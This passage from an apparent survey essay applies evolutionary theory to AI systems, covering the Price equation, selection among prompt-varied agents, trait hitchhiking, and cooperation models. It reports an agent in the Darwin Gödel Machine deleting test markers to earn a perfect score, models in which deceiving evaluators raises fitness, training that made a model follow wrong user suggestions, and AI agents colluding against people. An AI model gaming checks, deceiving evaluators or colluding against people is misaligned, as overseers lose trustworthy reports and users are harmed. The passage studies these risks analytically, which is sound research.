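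The coexistence result depends heavily on the AI needing fresh human content. Suppose the AI made 200 units whatever people did, and each unit cost a person 1 to make. The first human unit would attract attention worth only about 0.5, so nobody would create anything. This scenario is realistic at least in the short run, because a trained model keeps its abilities when people stop publishing. Yao and colleagues tested their model only with simulations, and they say it may not apply to the arts, where people produce less often and put more effort into each work.

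AI systems may also need people to repair them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) links the fates of the two populations through these repairs.

A failure can hit every copy of a model at once, and people can then choose to restore the models that have helped them. Helping people uses resources that a model's developers could spend on more copies, but selection can still favour some help because it insures the model against such failures.

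That may still not be enough help for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-serving activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful.

In their simulations, the required share is 32%. With the same settings, their formula implies that selection favours this much help only if people can restore nearly six times as many AI systems after a failure as the AI systems can restore on their own. If people can restore less than about twice as many, selection favours no help at all. People's capacity for repairs grows with their numbers, so both growth and decline are self-reinforcing. Of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, 52% reached the required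 share within ten human generations. More frequent early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI.

In this model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves never drive the human population to zero. When people become scarce, repairs stop, the AI population collapses and people recover, and the cycle can begin again. Lo and Zhao have no data on how AI affects human population growth, so their percentages are illustrative. The contrast between dependent and self-sufficient AI is more informative because it follows from how repairs work rather than from one choice of numbers.

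### Merger into one unit of selection

Dependence could also become so strong that humans and AI systems stop being separate competitors. Biologists use the term "major evolutionary transition in individuality" for events in which formerly independent entities become parts of a new individual that reproduces as a whole. Mitochondria, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Lo and Zhao note that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have considered whether humans and AI could undergo such a transition.

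Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that such a merger would require only a few conditions: pairs of humans and AI devices would have to differ, the differences would have to affect how many children people have, and the children would have to inherit the pairing. A law could ensure inheritance by requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. Selection would then act on the pair and could make each partner more dependent on the other.

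Rainey supports the idea that outside rules can create a new unit of selection with an experiment on 60 small communities of bacteria. Each contained a red and a green strain that were otherwise nearly identical. Every two days, the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains survived. This shows that selection on groups can overcome competition within them, although the experimenters imposed the group selection throughout and the strains had not evolved to depend on each other.

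Rainey discusses the objection that the argument would apply equally to hammers, since tools also affect survival and pass from parents to children. Rainey replies that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so the two can become dependent on each other much faster.

Speed is a problem for the theory in another way. If a certain kind of pairing gave people 5% more children, it would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half, whereas AI systems change within months. A company's update could also replace what a child's device had inherited, and if everyone received the same update, selection would have few differences to act on. Mitochondria pass almost entirely from mother to child, so they spread only if their hosts reproduce, but an AI system that can spread to strangers doesn't depend on its user having children.

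In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative and describes other routes. AI that does not reproduce could still change which people have more children, but this alone would not create a new individual. AI systems that reproduce independently could become partners, as the ancestors of mitochondria did, but the two sides would need ways to prevent cheating.

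Businesses might offer a faster route. They already compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy the system to start similar companies with new staff. Market competition could then favour the combinations of people and AI that reproduce most reliably, and people might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, because selection does not generally favour the partner that came first.

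The comparison with mitochondria is imperfect because a cell passes its mitochondria on to its descendants, while each new company would inherit only the AI system and the routines it holds, and would hire its people from outside. Such companies would be closer to competing AI lineages that use human labour as a resource than to a merger of humans and AI.

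## What fitness means for an AI system

Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, so any forecast of competition between companies, AI systems or people depends on what counts as a copy. There are several reasonable ways to count copies of an AI system, and which system wins can depend on the one used.

### What to count

Suppose a developer finishes three models in the same month and takes stock a year later. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an instance is one running copy. The counts might look like this:

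| | Copies of the weights | Running instances | Processors in use | Later models built from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small open model** | 50,000 | 30,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| **Chatbot** | 500 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| **Research model** | 10 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 6 |

The open model is the fittest by number of files, the chatbot by running instances, and the research model by computing power or number of descendant models. The best measure depends on the question. Most of the 50,000 files may sit unused, and the chatbot may disappear when its developer retires it, so the number of descendant models is probably the best guide to how AI systems will behave in five years. Computing power is a better guide to how much electricity they will use next year. One could also count prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model. Developers can move a successful prompt to a new model, so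 it can outlast the one it first ran on.

The choice also affects which strategies spread. In the Hawk-Dove example, an AI hawk facing human doves earns 4 and an AI dove earns 2. Hawks spread if developers copy the system that wins the most resources, but doves may spread, even though they earn less, if developers copy the system that draws the fewest complaints.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) measures fitness by counting only offspring that can themselves reproduce. In one test, a small language model wrote out a program that trained its successor, and Hintze followed the lineage for three generations, sampling 20 offspring in each. In every generation, 14 or 15 of the offspring were exact copies and the rest had errors that stopped them from working, so each parent's fitness was 14 or 15 rather than 20. Hintze also points out that a model that only copies its weight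 file can multiply but cannot evolve, because its copies do not differ.

Researchers also disagree about the unit of selection. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses whole trained models, which developers keep, modify or abandon. It treats the training of a single model as development, like the growth of an animal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, instead treat a model's possible answers as the population, so each training step is a round of selection that makes some answers more likely. Both choices are legitimate, but a result about one unit need not hold for the other. The analysis of whole models also assumes that a model's fitness does not depend on which other models are common, which excludes Hawk-Dove and every other game in which a strategy's success depends on its rivals.

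### Human fitness

For people, too, payoff and fitness can differ. Suppose hard bargainers earn more than gentle ones but have 1.5 children on average instead of 2. Suppose three people copy each hard bargainer's habits, while only one copies each gentle bargainer's. Hard bargaining then pays better and spreads by imitation, but its biological fitness is lower. Money and status increase biological fitness only if they lead people to have more children. The models above in which people change their strategies mostly count imitators rather than children.

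*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) identifies four elements in any process of selection: the unit that leaves copies, the arena in which units compete, the character that varies between them, and the measure of success that determines which become more common. In a two-population model, humans and AI systems are in separate arenas, so their fitnesses need not be measured on the same scale. The claim that AI systems are "fitter than people" has a clear meaning only when both compete for the same thing, such as electricity or jobs, and share a measure of success.

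### Selection and transmission

Even with an agreed count, a trait can become more or less common for reasons other than selection. George Price, whose manuscript on antlers started the field, published an equation in 1970 that separates the causes. Let z be an individual's value for some trait and w its fitness relative to the average, so that w averages 1. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

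Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection. It equals the average of w × z minus the average of z, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its copies. E(w Δz), the average of Δz weighted by each parent's fitness, measures change during transmission.

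Suppose half of a company's AI agents check 80% of their answers and the other half check 40%. Clients prefer careful agents, so each careful agent leaves an average of 1.25 copies and each careless one leaves 0.75. But the company shortens the prompt whenever it copies an agent, so each copy checks 8 percentage points less than its parent. Selection contributes (1.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40)/2 − 60 = +5 points, and transmission contributes −8. Average checking therefore falls from 60% to 57%. The fall is caused by the way the company copies its agents, so it isn't evidence that clients don't care about checking.

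Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, builds on a related idea from the biologist George Williams, who counted hereditary information as a unit of evolution only if selection changes it several times faster than imperfect transmission does. In the example, selection is weaker than transmission, so careful checking would fail this test. Frank adds that the more often a unit changes between rounds of selection, the less selection can shape it. This could matter for AI agents whose owners rewrite them weekly but compare their results only once a year.

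The equation is true by definition, so some critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is an identity but argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal relationships that were hard to see. The equation cannot predict what the company's agents will do in later generations, because that depends on the future choices of the clients and the company. Finding that the equation fits an AI system also does not show that the system evolves as organisms do, since Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives both natural selection and most common methods of training neural networks from it.

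### A tree of designs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endless tree in which no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. Program m has a fixed probability Qₙₘ of producing program n. Its fitness fₘ is the amount of computing resources that humans allot to its descendants. If yₘ(t) is the size of program m's population in generation t, then

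yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

Humans control the fitnesses in this model but not the designs. How far that would hold in practice is a separate dispute.

Average fitness can fall even when fitter programs leave more descendants. Suppose programs A and B start with one unit each. A has a fitness of 3, but its descendants all have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage has 3 units and B's has 1, so average fitness has fallen from 2 to 1.25. In the Price equation, selection adds 0.5 because A leaves more descendants than B, but transmission subtracts 1.25 because A's descendants are much less fit than A. Fisher's fundamental theorem, which says that average fitness never decreases, applies only when there is no mutation.

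From then on, A's lineage stays at 3 units while B's doubles every generation. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. If a lineage starts with one unit and grows to Z(s) units after s generations, its exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s increases. The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B's lineage takes over even though A is three times as fit at the start. A program's exponent is at least as high as any descendant's, because the descendant's lineage is part of its own.

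In one of Harris's examples, a lineage of programs can never make up for a single bad step. The original program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to produce a better or a worse successor. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, and half as much in each generation after that. If the first successor is worse, its descendants can only approach a fitness of 1, even if every later step is an improvement, while the descendants of a better first successor can approach 2. In the long run, only the lineage that improves at every step keeps its share of the population.

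Harris proves that average fitness does reach its maximum under a condition called η-locking, provided that the fitness of reachable programs has an upper limit. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever reproduces itself. Good designs then cannot be lost when their other successors turn out badly. If η is 10% in the example, the result changes completely:

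| Generation | A's share, no locking | Average fitness, no locking | A's share, with locking | Average fitness, with locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 75% | 1.38 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.40 | 65% | 1.65 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.84 | 65% | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.99 | 93% | 2.93 |

A weaker condition is that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least η times the maximum fitness, or 0.3 in this example.

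A developer can lock a design by keeping the old weights, which is technically easy, but keeping its fitness constant is much harder. Customers may abandon a model when a better one appears, and in Hawk-Dove an exact copy of a hawk gets a payoff of 4 among doves but −3 among hawks. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction, communication and coalitions between AI systems, as well as how humans and AI systems respond to each other's behaviour. Programs in the model also cannot merge their code, reuse parts of earlier systems or change how they design successors in response to the current population. The theory therefore describes which lineages grow when each design has a fixed fitness, but it cannot show whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable against others.

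High average fitness would not guarantee good results for people. Harris notes that if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome could be terrible even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of unfit programs may keep reappearing even with locking.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris also considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate resources. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population reaches the highest possible sum, which combines the most capability with the most successful deception.

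Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 2. A deceptive system with full capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable honest one has a fitness of 8. The deceptive type grows 25% faster per generation and would rise from 1% of the population to half in about 21 generations. But if evaluators caught a fifth of the deceptive systems and gave them a fitness of zero, the average fitness of the deceptive type would be 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as that of the honest type. Detection would have to improve as deception did, and the model does not include evaluators who learn.

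As a possible remedy, Harris suggests allotting resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though Harris accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria. Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a real example in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One version earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect made-up results.

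Lo and Zhao's model shows how slowly selection might correct a mistaken criterion. One of two actions succeeds 60% of the time, and a lineage grows fastest if 60% of its members choose that action. If the evaluator wrongly sets the target at 50%, then with settings from their simulations, the AI lineage nearly reaches that target within ten generations, and testing more variants only gets it there sooner. A lineage that behaves correctly grows faster, but only by about 2% per generation. If it starts as one in 10,000, it needs about 450 generations to reach half of the population. With a target of 55%, it needs about 1,800. A smaller error does less harm per generation but takes longer to correct. Correction also requires that a correct lineage exists and that real results continue to affect which lineages grow.

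### Selection in a simulated market

Harris's theory has not been tested on real AI systems, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) directly observed selection among language-model agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each round, they had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

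Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked a prompt at random from the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite it "with variation". A neutral control had no payments, and two randomly chosen agents left each round. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how they had done, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan to increase their profits.

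The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy market** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Token market** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral control** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes were statistically significant in both markets but not in the neutral control. As one would expect, late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

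The neutral control gives a rough estimate of change in transmission because, without selection, any consistent trend must come from how the model rewrites prompts. The rise from 38% to 67% could be chance, but ten runs are too few to rule out a tendency for the model to make prompts more careful. Some of the improvement in the accuracy market may therefore come from rewriting, although fewer than one agent per round left that market, so there was less rewriting than in the control. At the end, accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control, but token use was not. In the token market, both were significantly lower than in the control, so selection must have outweighed any tendency toward more careful prompts.

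The payment rules help explain why selection was stronger in the token market. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even when 80% of its answers are right, so few agents were at risk by the end. In the token market, an agent must use fewer than 100 tokens to break even, and the average agent was still losing 60 units per round at the end. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Token use would probably have fallen further in a longer experiment, so the result is not evidence of a stable state.

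### Traits that change together

The token market never penalised wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote more also tended to be right more often. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, and it was nearly as high in the neutral control. Biologists call characteristics that vary together correlated traits.

The Price equation shows how selection on one trait changes the other. Suppose fitness depends only on the number of tokens k, so that w = 1 − b(k − k̄), where b measures how heavily tokens count against an agent. The effect of selection on accuracy is then

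Cov(w, accuracy) = −b Cov(k, accuracy).

Longer answers are more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection for short answers reduces accuracy. If length and accuracy were unrelated, charging for tokens would not have changed accuracy.

Real buyers might notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens. On average, the final agents in their accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than those in their token market, but made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. Based on these averages, the accurate agents would probably have lost less money if the token market had also charged more than about 340 units per mistake. The collapse is therefore most relevant to work that nobody checks, or where mistakes cost the seller little.

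The experiment shows that selection on prompts can change AI behaviour without any agent intending it. It does not show how often this happens outside the laboratory, because the researchers designed the rules for removing and copying agents, adjusted some settings in a pilot, and used only one model and one kind of task. The two markets differed in both the fine for mistakes and the charge for tokens, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Agents did not trade or communicate, so their earnings in a round did not depend on what others did. The experiment therefore cannot test predictions about hawks, defectors or other strategies whose success depends on who else is present.

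Training a single model can also change traits that are correlated with the rewarded one. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in a later test. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the change.

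Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" because the reward did not explicitly target agreement with the user. But agreement was a good way to earn the reward, since following suggestions that are right half the time beats guessing among four options, which is right 25% of the time. Their simpler simulation isolates the effect better. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, and an irrelevant trait became more common when it tended to occur in good actions and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones.

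## How strategies spread among AI systems

The equations of evolutionary game theory rest on several assumptions: a copy has the same strategy as the original, new strategies appear rarely and through small random changes, the population is large enough for luck to average out, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. AI systems fit the first assumption better than animals do, since a copy of a model's weights can be exact. They fit the others worse, because developers redesign their systems deliberately, a few base models account for a large share of all agents, and copies of one model often work together.

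### Learning as selection inside one system

A learning system can follow the replicator equation without making copies of itself. Suppose a learner plays hawk with probability p, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After earning a payoff u, the learner raises p by αu(1 − p) if it played hawk and lowers p by αup if it played dove, where α is a small step size.

Take p = 50% and α = 0.1, with hawk earning 0.8 and dove 0.6. Playing hawk raises p to 54%, and playing dove lowers it to 47%. Each happens half the time, so p averages 50.5% after one contest. In general, if hawk earns h and dove earns d, the average change is

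p × αh(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αdp = αp(h − ū),

where ū = ph + (1 − p)d is the learner's average payoff. This is the replicator equation multiplied by α. The learner's probabilities take the place of shares in a population.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the learner's path approaches the path given by the replicator equation as the learner's steps become smaller. Their result covers any fixed period but not the indefinite future, in which small random deviations can add up. They also found that a second effect, probability matching, appears when their conditions do not hold. A learner affected by it might choose an option that succeeds 70% of the time on about 70% of occasions instead of every time.

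Two learners that play only each other behave like two populations. In Hawk-Dove, one therefore learns to fight and the other to yield, unless both explore a great deal. Exploration means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that in one standard learning method it adds a term to the replicator equation that acts like mutation. With V = 4 and C = 10, and with x and y as the two sides' probabilities of playing hawk, the equation for the first side becomes

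dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(2 − 5y)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))],

apart from a constant that sets the speed. The temperature τ measures exploration. If τ is above about 1.24 on both sides, the one-sided outcomes disappear and both sides settle at between 45% and 50% hawk. At that temperature, a learner picks the better of two options only 69% of the time when they differ by 1 point. A balance between humans and AI could therefore be stable if both sides chose this carelessly.

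Learning can also look stable while strategies are still changing. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of rock-paper-scissors, the average payoff stays at zero while the probabilities of the three moves keep circling one-third. A developer who watched only the reward would think training had finished.

### Where modern training departs from the equation

Language models commonly learn through policy-gradient methods, which adjust a score for each possible response and then convert the scores into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, in simple games, the size of the adjustment has the same form as the replicator equation but applies to the scores, not the probabilities. Converting scores into probabilities slows the spread of rare behaviours.

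Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a version for a behaviour that appears in a share π of a model's answers. If L = ln(π/(1 − π)), then

dL/dt ≈ 2kgπ(1 − π),

where g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives and k depends on the training method. In the replicator equation, a constant advantage makes L grow at a constant rate. Here the growth is slow when π is small. The table compares how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all answers, counting the time from a 10% start as 1.

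| Share at the start | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 76 |

A common strategy may survive training because the alternatives started out too rare, even if it is not evolutionarily stable. Reflection AI ran into this problem when trying to get its model to admit that it did not know an answer. The model rarely did so at first, so the company trained it on examples of such admissions before using rewards to reinforce them.

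Reflection AI fitted the constant k on a single run, then used a related equation to predict reward gains across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. However, the advantage g came from the company's scoring system and did not depend on what other agents did, so these results do not test predictions about games.

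The replicator equation also treats strategies as separate, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all its behaviour. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) explains that training on one example changes the model's predictions on others. For instance, rewarding a model for firmness in price negotiations could make it more stubborn with colleagues.

Learners that remember past rounds and value future rewards can depart further from the equation. Zheng and colleagues describe simulations in which two such learners sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by discovering win-stay-lose-shift. Learners that ignored experience or the future ended up defecting.

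### Training from human feedback

Developers also train models on human preferences, by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) treats this as a game between two populations of model instances, whose answers are either aligned with human values or misaligned. If only one answer is aligned, the judge chooses it, apart from occasional mistakes. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, a fair judge chooses each about half the time. Aligned answers then always do better, so both populations become aligned under the replicator equation.

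A biased judge can prevent this. Suppose the judge mistakenly prefers a misaligned answer to an aligned one 10% of the time, but chooses the first model's answer only 5% of the time when both are aligned. The first model then wins more often by being misaligned. Mattsson concludes that one model becomes misaligned while the other stays aligned.

With these payoffs, that is correct only if the judge favors neither model when both answers are misaligned. Mattsson assumes the judge has the same bias in that case, so the second model would win 95% of the time by also becoming misaligned, compared with 90% by staying aligned. The second model then does best by matching the first, while the first does best by differing from the second, and the populations cycle indefinitely.

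The bias also has to be extreme, because the first model must win more often through the judge's mistakes than fairly. Mattsson mentions a more ordinary danger, that a judge choosing between two equally accurate answers rewards something else, such as an authoritative tone.

### Redesign and borrowed traits

Developers choose many of their changes to AI systems because they expect them to help, whereas genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they help. For example, when Reflection AI's equation predicted that a bad habit would spread, the company changed the rewards or filtered the training data.

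AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which animals generally cannot do through their genes. An earlier version of Reflection AI's model had learned from rewards to admit ignorance, and the company used its answers to train a later version. Reflection AI also trained separate experts for practical tasks and for alignment, then combined their abilities in one model. A useful trait can therefore spread from one lineage to another without evolving again.

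An ESS resists rare newcomers, but a developer can weaken this protection by redesigning a large share of the population at once. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a developer that ran 10% of all agents could use one update to push tit-for-tat past the 6% share it needs to spread among defectors. Defectors could displace tit-for-tat only if they made up more than 94% of agents.

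A designer can also make changes that help only in combination. Suppose a new strategy needs two changes that are useless alone, and each occurs by chance in one copy in 1,000. They occur together in only one copy in a million, but a designer who understands the strategy can make both at once. García and van Veelen showed that sequences of new strategies can overturn any equilibrium of the repeated game, and deliberate search would probably find these sequences faster than chance.

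### Language models that reproduce

In Hintze's experiments, language models replicated themselves without a human designer choosing each change. In one experiment, 100 tiny models competed for computing power, and each inherited a text that described how to train its offspring. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from about 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations, because models that copied themselves accurately left more working offspring.

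More accurate copying leaves less variation for selection to act on. In another experiment, models passed on their weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as errors accumulated, but 12 survived by evolving a way to switch mutation off. These populations could still reproduce but could no longer adapt. Hintze concludes that evolution of this kind may limit itself.

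In one experiment, a new language model was trained from scratch on the output of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The new model reproduced that text almost perfectly, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of the original model's. Hintze thinks evolving a population of good copies this way is infeasible for now.

These results show that language models can undergo Darwinian evolution in a laboratory, but not that they could do so unaided. A large AI model wrote the original designs, and the experimental environment ran the training. Hintze did not test a less resource-intensive method, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy on inherited data that can vary. Developers already do something similar when they build a new version on an old one, so this may be the more important case.

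### Strategies passed on as advice

Agents can also inherit strategies as written advice, with no change to their weights. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with models that are now several generations old. Each population had 12 agents, all using the same model. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give away some of their resources, and recipients got twice the amount given. No pair met twice, but donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, along with some information about earlier donors. The richest half survived to the next generation. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions.

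Over ten generations, agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little overall change. Small initial differences may have affected the Claude results. In the three runs where cooperation rose, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

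These trends do not show that selection favoured generosity in Claude and selfishness in GPT-4o, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Half of the agents in each generation are new, so if they give 8 percentage points more than the survivors, average giving rises by 4 points per generation even if the survivors are no more generous than the agents they outlast. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out such a bias. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral control in their market experiment to detect it.

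The results also show some sign of selection. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations in the best GPT-4o run. But because every population used a single model, the experiment could not test whether generous Claude agents would compete successfully against agents based on other models.

In later experiments, Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models, whereas OpenAI's model had been the least cooperative in 2024. These experiments used a different game and selection method, so they do not directly replicate the earlier work, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's models will stay equally cooperative. Group size also mattered in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. On a scale from the worst possible collective result (0%) to the best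 (100%), groups of 4 sharing a common resource scored 91% and groups of 64 scored 15%.

### When copies meet each other

Cooperation can spread without reputation or repeated dealings if cooperators meet each other often enough. In a donation game, which *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses to study gossip among language-model agents, a donor gives up c to give someone else a larger benefit b. Suppose both agents in a meeting can donate, and a share x of the population always does. With probability r, called the degree of assortment, an agent meets another with the same strategy. Otherwise it meets someone at random.

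A cooperator receives help with probability r + (1 − r)x, so its average payoff is b[r + (1 − r)x] − c. A defector receives help with probability (1 − r)x, so its average payoff is b(1 − r)x. The difference is

rb − c.

Cooperation therefore spreads when assortment times benefit exceeds cost, however common it already is. Biologists know the same condition as Hamilton's rule, in which r stands for how closely two animals are related. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is r = 1/3. If 10% of the population cooperates, the payoffs are:

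| Assortment (r) | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Assortment arises when copies of a model meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example when a company has one model divide a task among many instances of itself. Agents that recognise copies of themselves can get the same effect by helping only those copies. Having only a few models does not by itself create assortment. If one model accounts for half of all agents and meetings are random, its copies meet each other half of the time, but agents based on other models also meet it half of the time, so they benefit from its help as much as its own copies do.

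For cooperation to spread, copies must also behave alike. Suppose an agent meets copies of the same model 60% of the time and random agents otherwise, but different prompts reduce the correlation between the copies' strategies to 0.5. Assortment is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, slightly too low for cooperation to spread in the example.

Cooperation can also depend on whom agents learn from. Zheng and colleagues report that in simulations on networks, clusters of neighbours sustained cooperation only if the neighbours agents played with overlapped with those they learned from. AI agents may work in one group while their developer updates them using results from everywhere, which would remove the advantage of clustering.

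Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups favoured cooperation in their simulations because some groups consisted entirely of cooperative agents by chance. This would not favour cooperation in a single round of their public goods game, because a contributor in a group of four gets back only half of its own contribution, whoever the others are. But many of the cooperative strategies kept contributing only if others had contributed in the previous round. Groups of agents with these strategies could keep cooperating for all 20 rounds, while groups with too many selfish members stopped cooperating.

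### Cooperation that leaves people out

Assortment could help AI systems cooperate with each other without making them more helpful to people. Suppose half of an AI agent's meetings are with people and half are with other AI systems, with r = 0.5 among the AI systems. Helping other AI systems spreads because rb − c = 0.5, which is positive. Helping a person lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount, c, but people do not share its strategy, so the agent is no more likely to receive help in return. Agents that help only AI systems therefore do better than agents that help everyone.

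If the agents could not tell people from AI systems, they would have to help everyone or nobody. Helping everyone would lower their own payoff in every meeting, but they would get the extra help from copies in only half of those meetings, so r would have to exceed 2/3 for helpfulness to spread. People would benefit in that case, but only as a side effect of cooperation among AI systems.

People can reward help in other ways. If a satisfied customer brings an AI system more than 1 unit of further business, helping people spreads even without assortment. The concern is therefore greatest where people have little influence over which systems developers keep. Cooperation among AI systems can also harm people directly, as when agents for rival companies agree to keep prices high. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to create agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to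 collude against people.

### Many agents but few models

An AI population can contain fewer independent decision-makers than agents. Suppose 900,000 agents each choose independently between two strategies with equal probability. The share using each strategy will almost certainly be within a fifth of a percentage point of 50%. If the agents are instead copies of three models, and all copies of a model make the same choice, there is a 25% chance that all 900,000 use the same strategy.

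Chance also has more influence on which model survives when few compete. In the Moran process, a 10% fitness advantage makes a newcomer about nine times as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of 100, but in a population of three it raises the newcomer's chance only from 33% to 37%. One model's victory over two others would therefore be weak evidence that it had the better strategy. Willis and colleagues' simulations have a similar limitation, because their 512 users chose among only six combinations of model and attitude, although each combination had many individual strategies.

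With so few models, developers can also consider how their own copies affect each other. Suppose helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, agents meet at random, and one developer's model accounts for half of all agents. If the developer makes every copy help everyone, each copy loses 1 per meeting but receives an extra 1.5 on average from the other copies, a net gain of 0.5. With a 20% share, each copy would lose 0.4 overall.

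But agents based on rival models also receive the extra 1.5, and they give up nothing. A developer that cares only about how well its own agents do would choose to help, while users who copy whoever earns the most would switch to a rival. The replicator equation describes the users' response but not the developer's reasoning. Ordinary game theory may better describe a few developers who anticipate each other's decisions.

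## Whether natural selection favours AI systems over humans

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will probably produce AI systems that act against people's interests, even if many developers try to prevent it. The argument is verbal and does not rest on a particular game such as Hawk-Dove. It has four premises:

1. AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries makes selection strong, so it will shape the most influential AI systems more than their designers' intentions do.
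3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
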